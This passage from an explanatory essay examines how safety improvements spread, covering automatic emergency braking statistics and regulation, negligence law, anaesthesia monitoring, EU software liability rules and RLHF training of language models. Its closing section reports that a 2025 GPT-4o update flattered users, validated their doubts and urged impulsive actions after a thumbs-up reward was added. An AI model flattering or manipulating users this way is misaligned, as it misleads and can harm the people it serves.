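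Seat belt use suggests that many buyers were also unwilling to pay for safety. Belts came with every new car and people knew much more about them than about airbags, yet around 1980 only about one American driver in ten wore one. Someone who won't take two seconds to buckle a belt seems unlikely to pay $250 for an airbag. Still, a driver who found belts a nuisance might have wanted an airbag because it requires no effort. Drivers may also have skipped both because they underestimated their risk of crashing, which is also a form of ignorance and lowers γ.

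The sales figures can't separate these explanations. That would take an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers received good crash data before they ordered. The unwillingness wasn't permanent, because carmakers were advertising airbags by about 1990, although federal rules were by then also pushing carmakers to install them.

### How automatic braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors, usually a camera, radar or both, to track what is in front of the car. It calculates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it. When that time gets short, the system warns the driver. It then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently.

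The difficulty is deciding when to brake. A car travelling at v m/s that decelerates at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It must therefore start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at its current speed. The table uses a = 9, roughly what good tyres can manage on a dry road, and leaves out the short delay before the brakes take effect.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest time to start braking |
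|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 1.6 metres | 0.3 seconds before impact |
| 25 mph | 6.9 metres | 0.6 seconds before impact |
| 50 mph | 28 metres | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| 62 mph | 43 metres | 1.5 seconds before impact |

At 12 mph the system can wait to brake until a crash is nearly certain, but at 62 mph it has to decide a second and a half before impact, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. Braking that early will sometimes be unnecessary, but waiting until a crash is certain means hitting things at high speed.

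### How many crashes it prevents

The best recent estimates come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. AEB reduced crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead by 49.1 per cent, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3 per cent. AEB is also improving. An earlier PARTS study, described in MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), found a 46 per cent reduction for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023.

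The researchers compared the crashes that AEB should prevent with control crashes that it shouldn't affect, because equipped cars may be driven more or less than others. If unequipped cars have 80 rear-end collisions for every 100 control crashes, and equipped cars have 40, then AEB has halved the rate. This method would mislead if AEB changed the number of control crashes, perhaps by stopping cars so sharply that others hit them from behind. But a check that used vehicles' actual mileage gave a reduction of 50 per cent, compared with 48 per cent by the usual method, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*.

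Carmakers help direct these studies, which is a reason for some caution. But in 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, had also estimated a 50 per cent reduction. PARTS knew whether a car left the factory with AEB but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so a working system may do slightly better than these figures.

AEB helps pedestrians much less. PARTS found that cars with a pedestrian version of the system had 8.5 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or others outside a vehicle. IIHS estimated in 2022 that the system reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. PARTS had too few cases to measure the effect on deaths and serious injuries precisely.

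### Repair savings and false alarms

Fewer crashes also mean lower repair bills. There are 2.2 million rear-end crashes a year, and AEB reduces them by 49 per cent, so it prevents about one reported crash a year for every 230 cars that have it. Assuming a crash does $8,000 of damage to the two cars, the saving is about $35 a car each year. Over 15 years, that is worth about $260 today at the 10 per cent discount rate used for the stamping plant. The true figure could be lower, because a bumper or windscreen with sensors in it costs more to replace, or higher, because drivers don't report every bump to the police. Much of the saving goes to insurers first, which helps explain why they pay to have cars tested.

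Fitting AEB also costs money. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said in 2024 that the industry had invested a billion dollars in the technology. That is only about $7 a car when spread over ten years of American sales, at roughly 15 million vehicles a year, but carmakers must also pay for the sensors in every car.

Drivers' main complaint is likely to be false activation, when the car brakes hard for something harmless, which can itself cause a crash. Suppose a system does this once in 100,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience it about every eight years, or nearly 30 times for each reported crash the system prevents. Drivers who judged AEB by their own experience could easily consider it a nuisance. The actual rate of false activation is uncertain, and NHTSA asked the public for data on it in November 2026.

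If false activations are this rare, basic AEB is probably a dominant improvement for drivers as a group. The repair savings cover at least part of its price, and the injuries avoided are worth much more.

### The 2016 pledge

Basic AEB spread quickly compared with most of the improvements in the earlier cases. In March 2016, NHTSA and IIHS announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the American market had promised to fit it to nearly all their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) sets out the terms. At least 95 per cent of vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded had to have AEB by 2023, and the target covered those up to 10,000 pounds, including heavy pickups and vans, by 2026.

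All 20 companies met the first target. Stellantis was the last to meet the second, fitting AEB to every heavier vehicle it built in the year to August 2026. IIHS declared the pledge complete on 2 December.

The performance standard was modest. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 mph to 15 still hits the one in front, though with 64 per cent less energy. The same 10 mph cut from 62 mph removes only 30 per cent of the car's energy. NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, which the pledge didn't cover.

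Many cars do far better than the pledge required, but buyers can't easily tell which ones. IIHS's president, David Harkey, advised buyers to check the spec sheet to confirm that a car has AEB. But that label can describe a system that barely slows the car in a car park or one that stops it on a main road. Akerlof's problem remains even when nearly every new car has some form of AEB.

### What crash ratings changed

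A rating lets buyers rely on somebody else's crash test. Consumer Reports did something similar for radial tyres in 1968. IIHS and NHTSA both publish results for AEB, NHTSA through its New Car Assessment Program.

The pledge required the level of performance that then earned an "advanced" rating from IIHS. In 2024 IIHS replaced that test with one at higher speeds, which also uses a dummy motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. In its reply to carmakers' petitions against its rules, NHTSA (2024) reported that the share of tested vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 43.5 mph in every run rose from 10 per cent in the 2023 model year to 56 per cent in the 2024 model year. Some of the increase could come from a different mix of cars in the second year. But carmakers take years to design a new model, so an improvement this fast suggests that many of them already had most of what they needed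 and lacked a reason to use it.

Ratings have never brought every carmaker up to standard, though. NHTSA added AEB to its ratings programme for the 2018 model year, and by 2022 about 65 per cent of new vehicles met its tests for braking behind another vehicle. Stability control and rear-view technology reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles while NHTSA relied on ratings to promote them.

Ratings also work only if buyers care about what the test measures. A driver who learns that a car brakes badly for other cars has a personal reason to choose a different one. If it brakes badly for pedestrians, the people at risk are outside the car and have no say in the purchase. Better information doesn't remove this split incentive. NHTSA made this point in 2024, when it doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian braking as fast as they had spread basic automatic braking. It had planned to start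 rating pedestrian braking for the 2026 model year. The journalist David Shepardson reports that it postponed this by a year at the request of carmakers, who complained that some test procedures hadn't been published.

### The 2024 standard

Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2021 to make AEB compulsory, and in May 2024 the regulator issued a standard far more demanding than the pledge. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and must avoid pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, when 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen. The standard includes two tests for false activation, and it doesn't let carmakers fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. NHTSA gave most companies until September 2029 to comply. (In the version it proposed in 2023, the 62 mph limit applied when the driver was also braking, and the limit for a car acting alone was 50 mph.)

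NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Rear-end crashes and collisions with pedestrians killed about 8,070 people in 2019, so the standard would prevent between 4 and 5 per cent of these deaths.

Carmakers objected most to the rule that the car must not touch the target. They asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. The rule is hard to meet because the moment of braking varies, by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA research that the Alliance cited. That research covered speeds of only 10 to 25 mph, but if a car that can only just stop in time from 50 mph brakes 0.15 seconds late, it hits the target at about 17 mph. It fails the test even though it has lost 88 per cent of its kinetic energy, which could easily save somebody's life. Allowing contact at up to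 6.2 mph would not have helped much, since a delay of only about 0.02 seconds leads to an impact at that speed.

A carmaker can pass the standard by making the system brake earlier, but this can cause false activations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA's Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) predicted that cars built to the standard would brake unpredictably, frustrate drivers and cost more, without making anyone much safer. It also pointed out that the group's members had already kept their promise to fit automatic emergency braking.

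NHTSA and the Alliance drew opposite conclusions from the same track tests. In 2023 NHTSA found one car that could avoid contact at every speed in every scenario. The Alliance replied that even this car failed some runs of the hardest test, and that one car's occasional success doesn't prove the whole industry can comply. NHTSA answered that the car wasn't designed to meet the new standard and cost less than the average new car, so compliance shouldn't need expensive equipment. It added that the law allows it to set standards that force companies to develop new technology.

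NHTSA's evidence showed that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029. It was weaker evidence of how often a car tuned to pass the tests every time would brake when it shouldn't, because two false-activation tests on a track can't reproduce millions of miles of ordinary driving.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests in November 2024. The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). The court put the case on hold that February while the new Trump administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The 2029 deadline stayed in force, so carmakers were unsure what they would have to build. Uncertainty like this raises W, the value of waiting, because a company that redesigns its brakes early may find that it didn't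 have to.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In preliminary tests, 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA also asked for comments on whether the standard is practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking, so it may change more than the deadline.

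The industry welcomed the delay, according to a short Cedar News item, *USA vill skjuta upp nya bromskrav i bilar* (2026), which credits the Swedish magazine Ny Teknik. CBT News' *Automakers demand urgent NHTSA overhaul* reports that carmakers had earlier urged NHTSA to repeal the rule.

Safety groups opposed the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary because carmakers had more than five years to comply and 90 per cent of new cars already had some form of AEB. She found it especially odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

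The 90 per cent figure doesn't show that carmakers could meet the 2024 standard, because it counts every car with the basic system. The argument about driverless cars is also weaker than it looks, since they can carry far more expensive sensors than a family hatchback. But NHTSA's announcement gave no figures for the 2025 models, so outsiders can't tell whether those cars failed badly or narrowly. The rapid improvement it reported in 2024 was at 43.5 mph, and progress may well have been slower at higher speeds and in the dark. Carmakers also had less reason to hurry, however, once the rule was under review.

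### How long new cars take to replace old ones

Whatever the deadline, the standard will apply only to new cars. If one car in fifteen is replaced each year, and every car is equally likely to be the one that goes, the share of the fleet with a feature that all new cars have is

share after t years = 1 − (14/15)^t

This share reaches half after about ten years. If owners always scrapped the oldest cars first, it would take seven and a half years. The actual time is between the two, because most scrapped cars are old but some newer ones are wrecked.

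| Years since every new car had the feature | Share of fleet, random replacement | Share of fleet, oldest scrapped first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 15 | 64 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 20 | 75 per cent | 100 per cent |

Half of American cars would meet the standard between about 2037 and 2039 with a 2029 deadline, or between about 2039 and 2041 with a 2031 deadline. Because the delay pushes all adoption back by two years, about two years of the full benefit would eventually be lost. Based on NHTSA's estimate, that is about 720 lives, spread over decades. The loss would be smaller if ratings lead carmakers to meet the standard early, or if carmakers use the extra time to make false braking rarer.

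## How liability and legal standards slow or speed adoption

The federal braking standard sets out in advance what carmakers must build. Most activities have no such rule, and courts get involved only when an injured person sues. The threat of damages raises b in the adoption inequality, because the decider may have to pay for part of the harm to other people. How much it raises b depends on whether courts blame a company for using an old method that its competitors also use.

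### Learned Hand's test

Someone who sues for an accident usually has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from an American judge, Learned Hand. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat. But the bargee who looked after it had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner must take a precaution if

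B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident (not the performance gain, as elsewhere) and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a bargee costs $10 a day and a sinking costs $25,000. In a crowded harbour, where an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking each day, the expected daily loss is $25, so the owner should pay for a bargee. In a quiet harbour, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected daily loss is $2.50 and the owner need not pay for one. This assumes a bargee would always save the barge. If a bargee could save it only one time in five, the precaution would be worth just $5 a day even in the crowded harbour. Judge Hand ruled that the Anna C's owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

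A dominant improvement passes this test easily because its burden, the cost minus the value of the extra output, is often negative. The stamping plant's new feeder costs £300,000 to introduce, but over ten years it produces extra output worth £614,000 and prevents £553,000 of harm. A court that accepted these figures would find the plant negligent for refusing it.

The plant might still not adopt it. Its own gain is £188,000 short of the £600,000 hurdle, so lawsuits would have to make it pay for about 42 per cent of the harm that now falls on other people. In practice, lawsuits can recover far less. A Harvard study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sued.

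### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and ten every evening. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater that afternoon after hearing the morning forecast or one like it. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. The crews of the Hooper and Montrose missed it because the only radios on board were their own, which weren't working.

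In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. Few tugs had radios, since only one company supplied them to its crews. But Hand reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but can't define it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges needed advance warning more than most ships did because it couldn't easily escape bad weather.

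If custom were a complete defence, no company would be liable for lacking a radio as long as nobody carried one. Companies would also have a reason to discourage each other from fitting radios, since the first to fit one would weaken the others' defence. Hand used the one company that supplied radios as evidence against the rest, saying that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

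The case did less to overturn custom than its reputation suggests. Hand found no settled practice either way, so the result didn't depend on his remark about a whole calling. According to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, the trial judge had relied on radios already being widely used, and Hand rejected that description but reached the same conclusion. Hand also left room for custom in the Anna C case, where he suggested that it might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

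A ruling like this also comes late. Hand ruled more than four years after the storm, and a tug owner in 1928 could not have been sure that a court would decide that way.

### Why doctors could rely on custom

Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently from other defendants, asking only whether a doctor did what competent colleagues customarily do. The usual reason given is that jurors can't judge medical risks for themselves. Under this rule, a surgeon in 1870 would have been safe from a lawsuit if he operated in a coat stiff with old blood, but in more danger if he tried Lister's carbolic acid and had a bad result.

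Custom therefore exposes early adopters to liability and protects late ones until most of the profession has switched, after which anyone still using the old method is at risk. Michael Frakes found evidence of this in a 2013 study of American states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. Where caesarean rates had been unusually high or low, they moved towards the national average, closing up to half of the gap. The change in law seems to have moved doctors towards the usual practice, whether or not it was the best one.

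When Washington state's Supreme Court decided Helling v. Carey in 1974, eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. A young woman had lost much of her sight to the disease, and the court held that her doctors should have given her the cheap, simple test despite this custom. If the test cost $5 (an assumed figure), finding one case would cost $125,000, which might be a fair price for somebody's sight. But the test also gives false alarms, and treating healthy people costs money and can harm them, which a full version of Hand's test would include in B. The case shows why judges hesitate to overrule doctors, and few other courts followed it.

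Many American states have moved towards judging doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do. English courts still give great weight to professional opinion, but since 1997 they have been able to reject a practice that has no logical basis.

### When fear of lawsuits delays a safeguard

Liability might also slow adoption. A carmaker that installs automatic braking can be sued whenever the system brakes unnecessarily or fails to brake, while one that doesn't install it can be sued only for leaving it out. A hospital that films operations to improve its use of checklists also creates recordings that patients' lawyers could use as evidence. And a company that changes a product after an accident may seem to be admitting that the old version was dangerous.

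Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to keep fear of liability from discouraging safety improvements. Under the rule, an injured person can't use repairs or improvements made after the accident to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. If a shop fits a handrail the day after a customer falls down its stairs, the customer can't use the handrail to prove that the stairs were unsafe. The customer can still use it to show other things, such as that the shop controlled the stairs, or that a handrail was feasible if the shop denies it.

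Rule 407 doesn't exclude evidence of improvements made before an injury, which matters when a company introduces an improvement only in new products. Suppose a carmaker improves its brakes in 2027, and in 2028 somebody crashes in a 2025 model with the old ones. The rule wouldn't exclude evidence of the new brakes. The carmaker could reduce this risk by recalling the older cars, but that adds to K.

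Manufacturers still have a strong reason to fix a defect, even if the fix can be used as evidence against them. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), California's Supreme Court argued that a maker of mass-produced goods is unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one case. If a fix would prevent 50 future claims and make five existing ones harder to defend against, the company should make it. The argument is weaker for a company with millions of old products in use and few new sales.

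Research suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher liability costs were associated with more research spending by American manufacturers when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical device patents fell in American states that capped malpractice damages, which suggests that liability had encouraged doctors to look for safer devices. But in another study, they found that medical implant patents fell by roughly a third after lawsuits over jaw implants in the early 1990s frightened the companies that supplied the materials, which earned little from implants and risked large losses.

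Liability can therefore deter useful products, particularly when it falls on a company that receives only a small share of the gain. But these studies measure research and invention, so they don't show how often companies leave a finished safeguard unused for fear of seeming to admit fault.

### Anaesthesia and its insurers

Anaesthesia is the usual example of liability working well. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists were a few per cent of insured American doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of the money insurers paid out. Harvard's teaching hospitals jointly owned their insurer, so one organisation had the records of accidents that each anaesthetist saw perhaps once in a career. In many of the worst accidents, nobody had noticed in time that the patient had stopped getting enough air.

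A committee of Harvard anaesthetists wrote standards that Harvard's hospitals adopted in 1985 and published in 1986. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Ventilators had to have an alarm that sounded if the tube came loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in October 1986 and later added the pulse oximeter to them.

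The insurer rewarded the Harvard anaesthetists with lower premiums, and some other insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who promised to use the new monitors. The discount gave them a benefit every year, even if they might never have had the accident the monitors were meant to prevent. The written standards also changed what counted as customary practice, so once the national society had adopted them, an anaesthetist who ignored them would have had trouble defending a lawsuit.

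Monitoring had other advantages over the surgical checklist. An oximeter's tone drops in pitch as the patient's oxygen falls, so anaesthetists can hear it working during ordinary operations. Unlike the checklist, it doesn't require the whole team to stop.

The number of lives the standards saved is less certain. John Eichhorn, who led the committee, reported in 1989 that the Harvard hospitals had ten serious accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterwards. The accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but even if the underlying risk had not changed, there would have been about a 21 per cent chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in the later period.

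A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff using oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death overall. Deaths caused by anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial this size could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction. In a 2006 analysis of American malpractice claims, Frederick Cheney and colleagues found that the share involving death or brain damage was already falling before the new monitors became common.

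Anaesthetists also got better drugs, better training and machines whose hoses can't be connected to the wrong gas. The size of the overall improvement is in dispute. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, cited a fall from about one death in 5,000 anaesthetics to one in at least 200,000. Robert Lagasse argued in 2002 that such figures compare different kinds of patients and use different definitions of an anaesthetic death. He put the rate in the hospitals he studied at about one in 13,000.

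By the early 2000s, American anaesthetists were paying considerably lower malpractice premiums, after inflation, than in the mid-1980s. Safer care probably explains much of this, although premiums also depend on investment returns and changes in malpractice law. The evidence is strongest that insurers and a professional society can spread a new practice quickly when it is fairly cheap and doctors can see it working.

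### Software in the European Union

Software makers have mostly avoided this kind of pressure. Their licences typically supply a program "as is" and disclaim responsibility for losses, and American courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses.

In four days, on 9 December 2026, the rules change for some of these losses in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. It covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet, as well as programs they install. (The original text applied to products sold after 9 December, while the old rules covered those sold before that date, so a product launched on the day itself would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum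 to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.)

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence when required, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect is likely. The company can contest any of these presumptions.

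The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the time, not just that its own engineers didn't know. It also stays liable for failing to supply a necessary security update while it still controls the software, though generally not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. A contract can't exclude any of this liability, even with an "as is" clause.

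The Directive also addresses the fear that an improvement will be treated as an admission of fault. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or because its maker later improved it. A company that starts writing new code in Rust therefore doesn't make its old C++ code legally defective by doing so.

The Directive's main limitation is the kind of loss it covers. People can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they didn't use for work. They can't recover for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, which are the usual results of a break-in. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive would not make a seller pay for these losses.

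For example, suppose a software company can remove a flaw for €200,000, and leaving it in creates a 1 per cent chance of a €50 million loss. The expected loss is €500,000, so Hand's test requires the fix. But if businesses would bear nine-tenths of the loss and the rest would be private customers' deleted files, the company's expected liability under the Directive is at most €50,000, so it would save money by leaving the flaw in.

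The Directive also needs national laws to take effect. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a business blog, reports that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so Austrians may have to rely on their older law for a while.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules in advance and applies without national laws to implement it. It covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps.

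| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | Products first sold from 9 December 2026 | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Main duty | Compensate people whom a defect harms | Sell products without known exploitable flaws, and fix new ones |
| Who enforces it | Injured people, through the courts | National authorities |
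| Cost of a breach | The victim's losses | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software | Exempt if non-commercial | Exempt if non-commercial; lighter duties and no fines for organisations that support it |
| Older products | Old liability rules apply | Exempt unless substantially modified, except from reporting |

Manufacturers must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also list the main components of their software, so they can tell when a flaw in someone else's code affects their product.

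The reporting duty is already in force, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports. A company that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities a warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. It must file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Small and very small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty covers products a company no longer supports, but the company doesn't have to search them for flaws.

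In the example above, the Act could change the company's decision. If its turnover is €1 billion, the largest possible fine is €25 million, and even a 1 per cent chance of paying it costs €250,000 on average, more than the fix. The chance of a large fine depends on whether regulators find the breach and are willing to impose one, and nobody knows yet how strict they will be. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

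The two laws may also reinforce each other, because from December 2027 someone whose files an attacker has destroyed could cite a breach of the Act's requirements as grounds for presuming the product defective. But the Act doesn't prescribe a programming language, so a company can keep using C++ if it manages the risks in other ways.

### The case for and against software liability

The case for liability rests mainly on the split incentive, since the software maker can prevent a flaw far more cheaply than thousands of customers can defend against it. Customers also can't see how secure a program is before they buy it, which is one reason the European Union gives for the Cyber Resilience Act.

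Critics worry that liability will discourage innovation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament's reply: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair for a program that wipes its user's files by itself. It fits less well when a criminal breaks into a program, because the attack is deliberate and even careful programmers leave some flaws in large programs. A law that held companies liable for every flaw would make them pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

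Insurance is also harder to arrange for software than it was for anaesthesia. One patient's accident doesn't make another's more likely, so an insurer can predict its yearly payouts fairly well, but a single flaw in a popular program can affect millions of customers on the same day. If software makers owed all the resulting business losses, some might be unable to buy enough cover, and a small firm whose component was used in a large product could go bankrupt. The Directive partly addresses these problems by excluding business losses and letting a small component maker and its customer agree that the customer won't pass the cost back.

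European lawmakers are still arguing about whether to go further. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

A common compromise is a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits if it has followed an approved list of practices. Engineers then know in advance what they must do, which Hand's test often doesn't make clear. But if nobody updates the list, companies can keep following it long after a better method is available, and use the same defence that the tug owner tried in 1932.

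## AI training methods said to be safer and more capable

No law prescribes how developers train AI models, so a safer training method spreads mainly if developers expect to gain from it. Researchers have claimed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and process supervision have a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. All the leading developers adopted RLHF. Process supervision beat the usual method in a well-known 2023 experiment, but the developers who have published their training methods mostly train their reasoning models without it.

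### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This makes it good at continuing a text, which isn't always what a user wants. When researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this, with help from about 40 contractors.

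1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. A separate reward model learned to predict their rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

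The scores in step 2 have a definite meaning. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent.

In step 3 the algorithm doesn't simply maximise the score, because the language model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. It maximises

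score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability after step 1)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times likelier since step 1 loses 0.46 points.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time when both models were that size. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

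Other measures of safety improved less. When the prompt asked it to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no less, and when someone asked for toxic text it produced far more. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and its 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues fixed most of this by mixing some of the original next-word training into step 3. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the affected tests, but still lagged on translation and two reading tests. They therefore described RLHF as a "low-tax" technique, though others later called the tax negative.

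The stronger claim depends partly on how one defines alignment. Ouyang and colleagues measured it mainly by how often contractors preferred a model's answers, which also measures how useful the model is. A model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so fixing that makes it more useful and more aligned by definition. The fall in made-up facts is better evidence, because made-up facts are a specific harm that researchers can count separately.

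### Why RLHF spread

In the adoption inequality, RLHF had a large P and a small K. Customers would pay for a model that did what they asked, so the developer kept much of the gain. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, although this figure excludes contractors' pay and earlier experiments. A developer could also add RLHF to a model it already had, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Users could see the difference within one conversation, much as surgeons could see ether working.

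OpenAI used RLHF for its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its competitors adopted the method. Models have since taken over some of the contractors' work. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had another of its models judge which answer was better in each of 66,000 pairs, then trained a reward model for helpfulness on those pairs. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

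### Useful, but tuned for approval

RLHF makes a model do more of whatever its raters reward, and safety is only one of the things they might reward. OpenAI asked the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT's training to put helpfulness first, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they evaluated the finished models. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues thought was perhaps its greatest limitation. A developer that wanted only the commercial benefit could have left this limitation unfixed.

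In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

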